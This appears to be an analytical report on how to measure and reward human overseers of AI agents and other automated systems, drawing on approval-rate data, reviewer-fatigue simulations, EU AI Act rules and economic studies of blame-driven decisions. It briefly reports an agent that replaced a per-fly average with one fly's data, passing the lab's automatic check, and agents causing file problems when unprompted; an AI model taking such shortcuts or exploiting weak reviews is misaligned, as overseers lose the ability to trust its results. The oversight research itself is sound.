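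The approval rate also depends on which actions reach the reviewer. Gomes and McPeak say in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the automated reviewer in Cursor, another coding tool, blocks around 4% of the actions it checks. That doesn't mean it is stricter than OpenAI's, because each company's software lets a different set of actions through unchecked. OpenAI's approval rate rises from 99.1% to 99.93% if one includes the actions that Codex carried out inside a restricted area without asking. A company could lower its approval rate by no longer sending safe actions to the reviewer.

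Approval rates also leave out users who turn off prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off all permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began with all prompts off. Those sessions add no approvals to the count. If the least patient users turn prompts off, the approval rate among the rest will fall even though nobody has become more careful. The omitted actions can also cause problems. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traced 105 of 290 reported problems partly to weak user review, and in 80 of those 105 the user had let the agent act without asking.

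Some people who turn off approval prompts still watch the agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic found that users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions when they were new and over 40% once they were experienced. The rate at which they interrupted the agent also rose, from about 5% to 9%. Someone who lets the agent run and stops it when it goes wrong may be overseeing it quite well, as long as the mistakes are reversible.

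Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they are willing to say no. But a user may reject a plan because it would build the wrong thing, and such plans are much more common than dangerous commands. Users could be rejecting more plans because they read them more closely, because more of them are unwanted, or both.

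### When overrides become rarer

The same arithmetic applies when a person checks a computer's recommendations, except that they are trying to catch wrong recommendations instead of harmful actions. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), discusses VioGén, a system Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. An outside audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but raises doubts about how independently the officers judge. If VioGén were right 95% of the time, officers who judged every case correctly would also follow it 95% of the time.

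An auditor can learn more by asking officers to record their own assessment before they see the system's, an arrangement the EDPS suggests auditors consider. Two officers might each end up agreeing with the system in 95 of 100 cases, when one had already reached the same answer alone in 93 of them and the other in only 60. The second officer relies on the system far more, which may be wise if the system is more accurate than the officer.

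A low override rate can also reflect an officer's management more than the officer's own judgment. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used a program to sort job seekers into three groups that received different kinds of help. Advisers had the authority to change the result, but the EDPS reports that they had too much work and too little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes.

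A higher override rate is not necessarily better. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some with advice from a fair AI system and some with advice from an unfair one. They were no more likely to follow the fair advice than the unfair, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A target of, say, 10% overrides would reward such people as much for changing good recommendations as for changing bad ones. The same danger arises when judges depart from a risk score.

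A fall in the rate is ambiguous for the same reason. Suppose an engineer reviews 1,000 of an agent's actions each month and vetoes 50 in January but 20 in December.

| | January | December, if the agent improved | December, if the engineer tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Harmful actions vetoed | 24 | 8 | 10 |
| Harmless actions vetoed | 26 | 12 | 10 |
| Missed harms | 6 | 2 | 20 |

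The two versions of December have the same veto rate but different numbers of missed harms. If vetoes and missed harms both fall, the agent and engineer together are doing better, whichever of them is responsible. If vetoes fall while missed harms rise, either the engineer is catching less or the agent has become dangerous in ways the engineer doesn't recognise. The manager may not know until spring which has happened.

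### What a stopwatch can measure

Review time is most informative when it is too short for the reviewer to have read the material. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which five cooperating AI agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Reading it at an ordinary speed would take about half an hour, so anyone who approved the result after a minute had not read the log. They might still have checked the answer on a map, which would have been quicker and perhaps more reliable.

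A long review is weak evidence of a careful one. The reviewer may have stepped away, or the screen may not show what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but allows whatever code the file contains to run. A reviewer who opens the file might find the problem in 20 seconds, while one who reads only the request won't learn what the file contains even after five minutes.

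Passi and Singh saw something similar during fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Researchers there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the flies. Instead it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to average, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The lead researcher called it "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Reviewing the final numbers for longer would not have exposed the shortcut, which the team found only by tracing the agent's steps.

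Some cases need more time than others. The EDPS notes that it takes less time to confirm that a picture shows someone driving than to judge whether it shows a driving offence. An experienced overseer will also be faster than a new one. It therefore makes more sense to compare an overseer's times with each other than with a fixed standard. Overseer A, who sorted actions into four piles by risk, should spend longer on actions that look odd than on those that look ordinary. An overseer who spends four seconds on every action is probably not sorting them. Review times are still only a clue, because some dangerous actions look ordinary and some alarming ones can be recognised as bad at a glance.

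Review time becomes a much weaker sign of careful review once it is a target. A minimum time rewards reviewers for leaving a case open on screen, while a target for cases per hour rewards them for approving cases without checking them. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, had the second problem. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, staff were responsible for checking the notices, but their performance targets put the number issued ahead of accuracy, and many processed notices without a proper review.

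### Tired reviewers

People who approve hundreds of requests may stop reading them. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research showing that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. If the same is true of approval requests, asking a person to review more actions could make a system less safe.

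*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who becomes less accurate after a set number of reviews. The simulation uses 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled each one by hand as safe, needing approval or forbidden. Fixed rules and a language model give each action a risk score. Low-scoring actions go through, and the rest go to the reviewer, who makes no errors in the first *C* reviews. After that, the reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%, which happens at the 65th review when *C* = 25.

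| Reviews before fatigue (*C*) | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the system refers too few actions, dangerous ones get past the automatic check, and if it refers too many, the reviewer is worn out by the time some of the dangerous ones arrive. The best policy lies in between, but Turan acknowledges that this follows directly from the assumed fatigue. The simulation shows what would happen if people tired in this way, but nobody measured fatigue in real people, so the percentages shouldn't guide staffing.

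Turan also measured how much reviewers disagree about risk, using language models in three roles as the reviewers. The "pragmatic" one rated 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52 on a standard scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this, but the example illustrates how much an approval rate can change when reviewers see the same actions and differ only in their attitude to risk.

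Anthropic has some evidence from paid human testers. When it inserted dangerous commands into their work, they blocked about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits Turan's assumption, but even the fresh testers were far from the perfect reviewer that the simulation starts with. The testers were not protecting their own files, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing human approval with its own product.

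If this kind of fatigue is common, a company that boasts of having a person approve every action may be rewarding the wrong thing. Its managers would do better to work out which actions need a person's attention and stop requiring approval for the rest.

### Measuring oversight of AI systems

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require makers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises the article as saying that overseers should be able to notice anomalies, guard against trusting the machine too much, interpret its output, and override or reverse it. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these systems. Under amendments agreed in 2026, the date is now 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028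 for AI built into regulated products such as toys.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no catch rate or false-veto rate that an overseer must achieve. The system's maker must decide which oversight measures are appropriate, as the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg explains in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' report of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company could document all of this and still not know whether its overseers catch anything. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do what is required of them at each decision.

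The Dagstuhl participants proposed measures of the organisation, such as documentation and costs, and of overseers, such as knowledge, motivation and mental workload. They also proposed measuring how long interventions take to resolve a problem and whether the overseer followed the agreed procedure. Most of these measures describe conditions that should help oversight. Passi and Singh similarly argue that overseers need to understand the system, see what it is doing and be able to control it before they can intervene effectively. An overseer will probably fail without these conditions, but may still approve everything even when all of them are met. Rewarding the conditions themselves would therefore produce more training and better records without necessarily improving oversight.

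Only one item on the Dagstuhl list compares an AI system's performance with and without oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of the seminar, similarly judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To apply that standard, someone has to find out what would have happened without the overseer, which a log of approvals and review times doesn't contain.

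Researchers can avoid this problem in an experiment, where they choose the tasks and know which actions are overreach. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approval by a person, automated review and rules that users write themselves. For each, it measures how much overreach is blocked, how many required actions are completed, how many prompts the user sees, and how long the user spends on them. Blocked overreach corresponds roughly to the catch rate, and required actions left undone correspond roughly to the false-veto rate.

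## How overseers behave when judged by visible failures and complaints

A manager who can't run an experiment still has to judge overseers by something, and losses and complaints come to the manager's attention without anyone looking for them. Overseers know this, and those who expect the manager to react to each loss or complaint have a reason to make the decisions that produce the fewest, which may not be the decisions that do the most good.

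| Result | Who notices | What reaches the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Missed harm | The victim, and perhaps a newspaper | A loss, with the overseer's name on the approval |
| Correct approval | A customer who expected nothing less | Nothing |
| False veto | The blocked customer | A complaint, unless the customer gives up |
| Prevented harm | Nobody, except perhaps the thief | Nothing, or a complaint from the thief |

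Suppose the analyst's penalty is *M* in blame for a missed harm and, on average, *K* in complaints for a veto. If an action has probability *p* of harm, the expected penalty is *p* × *M* for approving it and *K* for vetoing it. An analyst who cares only about staying out of trouble will veto when *p* is above *K*/*M*. The best threshold depends on the benefit of a harmless action and the loss from a harmful one, but neither appears in this formula.

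Self-interest can reduce the good that overseer A does, even though A reads the evidence equally well in every case. A did the most good, a gain of 360, by vetoing above 4.8% risk. If *M* is 20 and customers rarely complain, so that *K* is 0.2, a self-interested A vetoes above 1% risk instead, and the gain drops to 323. If complaints are a serious nuisance and *K* is 10, A vetoes only above 50% risk, and the gain is 274.

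### Rewarding the part of the job that shows

Blame can also change how hard an overseer looks for problems. The standard account is Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), a paper on what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job.

In a simple version, a worker divides effort between two tasks that are equally tiring per hour. The employer pays a salary plus a bonus of *a*₁ per unit of effort on one task and *a*₂ on the other. The worker will put all the effort into whichever task pays more, so both get done only if *a*₁ equals *a*₂. If the employer can't measure one task, its bonus has to be zero, and any bonus for the other task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. When the unmeasured task is essential, it may therefore be best to pay no bonus. This works only if the worker is willing to do a reasonable amount of both tasks for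 a flat salary.

A bank can measure how well a fraud analyst avoids losses, but it hardly sees the work of clearing unusual payments that are harmless. Of A's 40 unusual payments, 34 were harmless, and A could have released most of them after phoning the customers. But if the bank penalises only missed harms, a ten-minute call protects A no better than a ten-second veto, so the bank gets more vetoes and less investigation. A flat salary removes this incentive, but an analyst who doesn't care about the work may then approve everything without reading it.

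### Complaints from people who want a yes

*The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) shows how complaints can also distort decisions, even though they come from the people whom false vetoes hurt and so might seem to offset a bias toward vetoing.

If an official wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the applicant complains, and a superior investigates and finds the mistake. If the official wrongly grants the benefit, the applicant has what they wanted and says nothing. An official can therefore avoid investigations by granting the benefit even to applicants who aren't entitled to it.

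*Drive and Wave* (Prendergast 2021), a later paper on policing, contrasts this with an online shop. When a customer doesn't complain, Amazon can conclude that the parcel arrived, because the customer and the company want the same thing. A bank can't conclude from its customers' silence that all is well, because its analysts may have approved every payment, including thefts.

Prendergast argues that some of the habits people dislike in public agencies are sensible responses to this problem. Agencies may ignore legitimate complaints, bias investigations against complainants, delay decisions too long, and monitor staff when monitoring isn't needed. Ignoring justified complaints, for example, gives officials less reason to give in to unjustified ones.

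### Hiding behind the decision nobody can check

Some officials have more to fear from criticism than others. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, models officials who want to do a good job but also want to look able to colleagues or future employers. (A British health service manager quoted in the paper was anxious to avoid "making a mistake that someone can criticize me on".)

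In Leaver's model, a regulator can be tough on an electricity company by reviewing its prices, or generous by leaving them alone. It should be tough if the company's costs are low and generous if they are high, and both are equally likely. The regulator gets a hint about the costs, and an able regulator's hint is more often correct. Regulators know how able they are, but outsiders don't. The company protests whenever the regulator is tough by mistake, but never when it is generous. Outsiders therefore learn whether a tough decision was right, but not whether a generous one was.

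Suppose half of all regulators are able and get hints that are right 90% of the time, while the other half get hints that are right 60% of the time. If all regulators follow their hints, outsiders who see a correct tough decision will put the chance that the regulator is able at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. After a mistaken tough decision, they will put it at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. They learn nothing from a generous decision, so their estimate stays at 50%.

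A less able regulator who follows a hint to be tough can therefore expect a reputation of 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 20%, or 44%, but can keep 50% by being generous. An able regulator can expect 56% from toughness, so has no reason to avoid it. Regulators who doubt their own judgement, and care enough about their reputation, will therefore sometimes be generous against the evidence. They can't always do this, because outsiders would then assume that any tough regulator was able, and the less able would want to be tough too. The bias is modest with these numbers, since less able regulators would follow a hint to be tough about 87% of the time even if they cared about almost nothing but reputation.

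Outsiders can usually find out that an overseer's approval was wrong, but they can't check a veto. In Leaver's model, less able officials become too tough if critics speak up only about generous decisions. Overseers who know they are bad at telling harmful actions from harmless ones may therefore be the most tempted to veto reflexively. In the model, the bias disappears if outsiders learn the quality of both kinds of decision, or of neither.

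Leaver tested the theory on the state commissions that regulate American electricity companies. When a company's costs are falling, a review would lower its prices, so a commissioner who wants to avoid complaints doesn't start one. Leaver reasoned that commissioners with longer terms would worry less about their next job and so start more reviews when costs were falling. If companies were instead bribing commissioners, longer terms should lead to fewer reviews, because the two sides would have more time to build a corrupt relationship.

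Six-year terms for regulators, compared with five-year terms, were associated with a yearly chance of a review about 12 percentage points higher for companies with the lowest operating costs, and no higher for those with the highest. They were also associated with household bills about $20 a year lower. States choose the length of these terms, and those that prefer long ones may regulate differently in other ways. Leaver used statistical methods to allow for this, but they are less reliable than assigning terms at random.

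### Los Angeles police officers who drove past

A police officer who stops a suspect is somewhat like an overseer who vetoes an action, and an officer who drives past is like one who allows it. The suspect knows who made the stop and can complain, but the victim of a crime that a passing officer ignored may not know an officer was there.

In the late 1990s the Los Angeles Police Department discovered that members of an anti-gang squad had been committing crimes, and the scandal led courts to overturn more than 100 convictions. From 1998 the department investigated every complaint from the public. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 9,244 in 2000. The department removed 60 officers in 1998, compared with an average of 13 a year from 1992 to 1997. An officer with an open complaint could not get a promotion or transfer, and the average investigation in 1999 lasted almost nine months. In November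 2002, facing a huge backlog, the department began letting commanders dismiss complaints they considered frivolous, but did not publicise the change.

Prendergast found that arrests per crime fell by 40% after the 1998 reform and had returned to their old level by 2006. Officers called what they were doing "drive and wave". In nearby areas policed by the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which had not changed its rules, arrests per crime varied by no more than 4%. The 40% is a raw figure for all crimes. When Prendergast compared the two forces station by station for serious crimes, the fall was between 12% and 26%, depending on which stations he included and how much weight he gave to common crimes.

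Prendergast's model explains why even an officer who means to follow the rules might drive past. An encounter can escalate, or investigators can misjudge it afterwards. Suppose an officer values a likely arrest at 5, the effort at −2, and being disciplined at −100, and a lawful stop has a 10% chance of looking like excessive force. If 10% of the stops that look that way lead to discipline, the expected penalty is 1, so the officer gains 2 overall and makes the stop. If 50% of them do, the expected penalty is 5, and the officer does better by driving on. More frequent discipline still deters officers who intend to use force, but it also deters officers who mean to follow the rules from making stops.

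Penalizing officers for ignoring crimes could restore the balance, but the department seldom did so. In the first quarter of 2005 it upheld 71 complaints of neglect of duty, and only nine were for failing to investigate properly. Prendergast doubts that bonuses for arrests would help, because a street officer makes only five or six arrests a year for serious crimes and might be tempted to make false ones. He suggests that supervisors check random unsolved cases to see whether the officer followed up.

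Arrests for violent crimes fell in much the same way as other arrests, which suggests that officers weren't only avoiding bad arrests. Homicides in the city rose by 49% from 1998 to 2002 while staying level in the sheriff's areas. Prendergast thinks the reform probably contributed to the rise, though he notes that homicides had previously been falling faster in the city, and he draws no conclusion about crime as a whole. The recovery in arrests after 2002 is harder to interpret than the fall because William Bratton, who had promoted assertive policing in New York, became chief that October, and officers may have been responding to him as well as to the new rules.

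The later system did not protect the public well either. Recorded use of force rose from 0.85 incidents per 1,000 serious crimes in 2002 to 1.19 in 2003. In the last quarters of 2006, 2007 and 2008, the department upheld only 41 of 2,095 complaints about force, discourtesy, discrimination and racial profiling. A manager who counted upheld complaints would have thought policing had improved greatly.

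### Approving drugs too slowly or too easily

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, faces the opposite pressure. Journalists can find the victims of a dangerous drug it approved, but patients who die because it delayed a good one are harder to identify, since they die of a disease they already had. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary from the free-market advocacy group FEE, calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard" and argues that the FDA is far too conservative because they go unseen.

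That argument is about motive. To find out whether the agency is too strict, someone has to work out how strict it should be. By convention, a drug trial allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates what that chance should be for different diseases by weighing the side effects of a useless drug against the harm of withholding one that works.

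In an earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) scored each disease from 0 to 1 using American figures on deaths and disability. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71, prostate cancer 0.05, and the side effects of medical treatment 0.07. By the threshold formula, a regulator should reject a pancreatic cancer drug only if the chance that it is useless exceeds 0.71/(0.71 + 0.07), or 91%. For prostate cancer the figure is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.07), or 42%. They also chose the size of each trial, since a larger one gives better evidence but exposes more people to a possibly useless drug and delays a good one for everyone else.

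Isakov and colleagues estimate the optimal chance of approving an ineffective drug at 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer. In the earlier version of the analysis, the usual 2.5% threshold was too strict for 20 of 25 deadly diseases and too lenient for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer. A regulator acting out of fear should be too strict for every disease, so fear of blame alone doesn't explain this pattern. Using one threshold for every disease looks more like habit, and Montazerhodjat and Lo say that trial designers took the 2.5% figure from manufacturing.

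The figure for pancreatic cancer is also high because the calculation assumes that an effective drug would relieve the whole burden of the disease, although most drugs relieve only part of it. If a pancreatic cancer drug relieved a tenth of the burden, the score would be about 0.07. For a similarly rare disease with that score, the calculated figure is 4.5%, much closer to the convention.

The FDA has some discretion and, according to UCLA Anderson Review, accepts a higher risk of failure in drugs for patients who have few other treatments. Still, according to the blog post *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first approach in the agency's new guidance on trial design is to calibrate to the rate of false approvals.

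### Bail judges who could share the blame

To show that blame itself affects decisions, a researcher would have to change who gets blamed while keeping the evidence the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a case close to this in Kentucky.

Judges there decide within minutes, over the phone, whether a defendant must post money to leave jail. A judge who doesn't require money looks careless if the defendant is arrested again or misses a hearing. Before June 2011, court officers could tell the judge whether a simple points system rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. A new law then kept the same points system but recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

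Judges already had the risk levels, so this recommendation should have made no difference if recommendations only inform judges about risk. But if recommendations also let judges share the blame with the legislature, judges should have become more lenient towards low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright compared about 131,000 decisions before and after the change, using high-risk defendants as the comparison group, and found that lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 50%.

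Some of that rise could have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law made them consider them. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After accounting for the remaining cases, the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% among cases near the border between moderate and high risk. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points for people who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a score.

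Albright's comparison is good evidence that judges were responding to something other than new information about risk, but it may not have been blame. Some may have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes. Others may have wanted to avoid giving a reason for overriding the recommendation, although a phrase such as "flight risk" was enough. The study also doesn't show that judges had been too harsh before. They had been lenient in 32% of cases and the recommendation covered 90%, so the legislature was asking for a much higher threshold for harshness than judges had used.

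### Telling caution from self-protection

A high veto rate is not evidence that overseers are protecting themselves. They may be right to veto often, because the greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be to justify a veto. Public anger after a disaster may fairly reflect how much people mind such disasters. The prospect of blame also gives an overseer who would otherwise approve everything a reason to read the files.

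A cautious overseer responds to changes in the risk or the stakes, while a self-protective one responds to changes in what other people will see. A manager can tell them apart by looking for cases where the risk or the stakes changed but what other people would see did not, or the reverse.

| Change at the bank | Cautious analyst | Self-protective analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Each theft costs customers more, but managers don't notice | Vetoes more | Carries on as before |
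| The manager takes the blame for approvals under $500, without checking them | Carries on as before | Vetoes fewer of these payments |
| Newspapers report a fraud that could not happen at this bank | Carries on as before | Vetoes more |

The condition "without checking them" matters because a bad payment would be less likely to get through if the manager checked, and a cautious analyst should then veto less too.

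Elections provide a test of this kind for judges. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and they returned to normal soon afterwards. Changes in how dangerous defendants were are unlikely to explain this timing. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed, so the extra detention seems to have added little safety. Albright also cites an earlier finding by the same researchers that judges become harsher after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. That is weaker evidence of self-protection, since a local crime might reasonably make a judge more worried about crime in the area.

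A bank that finds its analysts protecting themselves may not need to replace them. An analyst who thinks only of blame and complaints vetoes when the risk exceeds *K*/*M*. If *K* is 1 and *M* is 21, this threshold is 4.8%, the same one a public-spirited analyst would choose. A pay scheme could aim for that ratio instead of letting the loudest complaints determine it.

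## Scoring overseers on approved actions and stated probabilities

The simplest such scheme copies the bank's gains and losses. The analyst earns *B* points for each approved action that turns out harmless, loses *H* points for each that turns out harmful, and gets nothing for a veto. The total is the *net-benefit score*. With *B* = 1 and *H* = 20, approving an action with probability *p* of harm earns 1 − 21*p* points on average. An analyst who wants points will therefore approve an action only when *p* is below 1/21, or about 4.8%, which is also the best threshold for the bank.

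The bank can run this scheme without finding out what a vetoed payment would have done. The analyst estimates each payment's risk before deciding, and loses points if the estimate is too high or too low. Analyst A scores 835 by vetoing payments above 4.8% risk and would score zero by vetoing everything.

The score also rewards investigation, which a penalty for missed harms alone does not. An analyst earns nothing by vetoing one of A's odd-looking payments, which carry a 15% risk. If a phone call can settle whether such a payment is genuine, the analyst can approve the 85% that are, so each call earns 0.85 points on average.

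In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) suggest the same idea for a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The company can offer an expert a percentage of the profit and ask which to build. The expert then has the same goal as the company, so the company can follow the advice.

### A score for decisions, not for rankings

A and B both score 835, although A scored 360 more than they would have by approving everything, and B scored 60 less. The score depends on the caseload as well as the decisions, so someone who approves 1,000 harmless actions without reading them scores 1,000, which is higher than A's score.

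To correct for this, the bank would have to subtract what each caseload would have earned with no vetoes, a figure it doesn't have. (Assigning cases at random would make the figure roughly equal for both.)

The incentive still works because the analyst can't change the missing figure. Whatever the caseload, the analyst scores highest by vetoing cases above 4.8%. The bank can therefore use the score to set pay, even though it would be foolish to promote the top scorer. This assumes that analysts can't choose their cases, since anyone who could would take the safe ones.

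### Caps, late discoveries and private interests

The threshold depends on the ratio of the penalty to the reward, so changing one without the other changes the analyst's decisions. Suppose the bank caps the penalty for a mistake at two points. Approving now raises A's expected score whenever the risk is below 1/(1 + 2), or one in three, so A vetoes only the alarming pile. If the bank instead reacts to a scandal by setting the penalty at 200, the threshold drops to 1/201, or about 0.5%, and A vetoes even the slightly-off pile. Either change reduces the good A does.

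*Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that researchers misread people's choices if they pay them by one scoring rule and grade them by another, because the scoring rule determines the range of beliefs for which each choice is best. A manager who caps the penalty at two and then faults A for approving a payment with a 15% risk makes the same mistake.

The bank could keep the cap and restore the ratio by awarding 0.1 points for each harmless approval. But the phone call would then be worth only 0.085 points, and the analyst might not bother to make it.

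Late discoveries have the same effect as a cap. If the bank discovers only half of the harmful approvals before it finalizes the score, the expected penalty is ten points and the threshold rises to 1/11, or 9.1%. Deducting 40 points for each discovered harm would correct this, provided the bank knows that it discovers half.

An analyst may also care about the decision itself. If each veto brings complaints that bother the analyst as much as losing 0.2 points, the threshold rises to 1.2/21, or 5.7%. Craig Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with experts who have such interests. Chen and colleagues describe its solution as compensating the expert for whatever they lose when the decision maker chooses an option they like less. Here the bank would add 0.2 points to the analyst's score for each veto. But the bank has to know how large the interest is, and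 an analyst who takes bribes will not report the amount.

These calculations assume that the analyst cares only about the average number of points. If losing 20 points bothers an analyst more than gaining one point 20 times pleases them, they will veto too much, even with the right ratio.

### Asking for a probability

The manager learns from a veto only that the analyst thought the risk was above some threshold. If the analyst also states a probability, the manager can check whether actions rated at 3% turn out harmful about 3% of the time. The manager can also move the threshold without asking the analyst to judge risks differently.

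The usual way to score such statements is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. If the analyst states a probability *q*, the penalty is (1 − *q*)² when the action proves harmful and *q*² when it proves harmless. An analyst who says 10% loses 0.81 points in the first case and 0.01 in the second. If the analyst believes the true risk is *p*, the expected penalty is

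*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term on the right is zero when the analyst states *q* = *p* and positive otherwise, so the analyst does best by being honest. Statisticians call a rule with this property *strictly proper*. A rule is merely *proper* if honesty does at least as well as any other answer. As Chen and colleagues note, always paying an expert $5 is proper but gives the expert no reason to be accurate.

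The second term, *p*(1 − *p*), is the penalty that even an honest analyst expects because the outcome is uncertain. It is harmless in weather forecasting, where the forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. But an analyst's forecast determines whether the bank will ever see the outcome.

Suppose the bank approves every action that the analyst rates at 4.8% or less, vetoes the rest, and applies the Brier penalty only to approved actions. An approved action with an honest rating of *p* then carries an average penalty of *p*(1 − *p*), and a vetoed action carries none. To get the best score, the analyst should therefore rate every action above 4.8%, so that the bank vetoes it, unless certain that the action is harmless.

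An obvious repair is to add a bonus for each approval. A bonus of 0.25 looks natural, because *p*(1 − *p*) is never more than 0.25, so no honest approval would lose points on average. But the bonus is too generous. Let *t* be the threshold, 1/21. An analyst who wants to get an action with a higher risk approved has to state *t* or less, and the least costly lie is *t* itself. The expected score is

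0.25 − (*p* − *t*)² − *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.25 − *t*² − *p*(1 − 2*t*).

This is positive when *p* is below (0.25 − *t*²)/(1 − 2*t*), which simplifies to 0.25 + *t*/2, or about 27%. The analyst will therefore rate an action with a 20% risk at 4.8% and collect the bonus.

For the analyst to switch from approval to veto at a risk of *t*, the bonus has to equal the penalty that an honest analyst expects at that risk, which is *t*(1 − *t*), or about 0.045. If the analyst approves an action whose true risk *p* is above *t* and understates that risk as *t*, the average score is (1 − 2*t*)(*t* − *p*), which is negative.

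| Bonus per approval | Actions the analyst approves | A's gain over approving everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | −475 |
| 0.25 | Risk up to 27% | 274 |
| 0.045 | Risk up to 4.8% | 360 |

A manager could catch the lie in the middle row. A would rate all 40 odd-looking payments at 4.8%, which implies that about two would be harmful, but six would turn out to be. The manager could see this only because the bank approved the payments. An analyst who overstates risks to get actions vetoed leaves no such evidence.

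Even with the right bonus, the Brier score is a weak incentive when harm is rare. Writing 0% for an action whose risk is 3% loses an analyst only 0.0009 points on average, about a fiftieth of the bonus for one approval. An analyst in a hurry may not care about the difference between 0% and 3%, but the bank would if it later lowered its threshold to 1%.

### Lenders have the same problem

A lender learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) considers a lender who asks people in a community how likely their neighbours are to repay. In its example, the lender makes a loan when the stated chance of repayment is above 60%, and pays the recommender by a version of the quadratic rule behind the Brier score. Someone who thinks a neighbour has a 30% chance of repaying earns nothing by saying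 so, but can expect about 0.40 points by claiming slightly more than 60%.

One remedy is to award 0.52 points for each refusal too, which is the score an honest recommender would expect for an applicant exactly at the threshold. But someone who knows nobody in the village could then reject every applicant and collect 0.52 points each time. York and colleagues instead use a rule devised by Robert Winkler, which lets the lender place the lowest expected score at the threshold, so that a refusal can earn zero points.

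Some lenders have paid agents for results. York and colleagues cite a scheme in West Bengal that paid local agents according to repayment rates, and its borrowers repaid more reliably than those in nearby group lending schemes. But an agent can also raise the repayment rate by turning away every applicant who seems doubtful, including many who would have repaid.

### Betting on decisions

A bank could also let several analysts bet on each payment. In the 1990s the economist Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which people bet on what would happen under each possible action. The decision maker takes the action with the best forecast outcome and cancels the bets on the other actions. Each forecaster earns points for improving on the previous forecast.

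Chen and colleagues give an example in which an expert gains by lying. Suppose the market gives solar energy a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. An expert agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If the expert says so, the company builds wind and cancels the bets on solar, so the expert earns nothing for the correction. If the expert also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company builds solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar estimate.

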